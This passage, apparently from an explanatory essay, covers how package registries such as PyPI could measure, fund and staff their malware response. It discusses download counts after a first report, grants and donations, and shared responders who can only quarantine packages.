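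Published data can supply some of that pressure, since customers and journalists can use it too. ICANN's dashboard now separates allegations from cases with enough evidence to act on, according to CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement*. The choice of measure matters more for package registries. Suppose a registry removes 99 obscure fakes an hour after the first report but takes 24 hours to remove a compromised package as popular as LiteLLM. Its median handling time is an excellent one hour. Between report and removal, however, the fakes, at 60 downloads a day each, are downloaded about 250 times in total, and the popular package 1.1 million times. Registries should therefore publish the number of downloads after the first report, along with the time from upload to first report, which shows how well they detect malware.

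None of these designs pays for staff. In September 2025 the Python Software Foundation, Sonatype and the operators of several other registries said in a joint statement that open infrastructure is not free, and suggested that heavy commercial users help pay for it. Charging could damage the free access that made registries useful.

Grants can also cause problems. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew from a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation because the terms would have restricted its diversity work. The money would have paid for tools to check every upload to PyPI automatically, instead of waiting for reports. In January 2026 Anthropic gave the foundation the same amount over two years, partly for the same purpose. That is $750,000 a year, as much as the five employees in the earlier calculation would cost. Model providers have good reason to pay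 because their agents add to the downloads, but a registry that relies on one provider may hesitate to criticise it.

The same money would cover more registries if they shared responders. PyPI gets only about six malware reports a day, and most are quick to resolve, so someone on duty for PyPI alone would spend nearly the whole night waiting. That person could also cover the Rust and Ruby registries and ClawHub. Attackers would have a strong reason to target an account with power over several registries, so shared responders should only be able to quarantine items. Each registry's own staff should decide the next morning whether to delete them.
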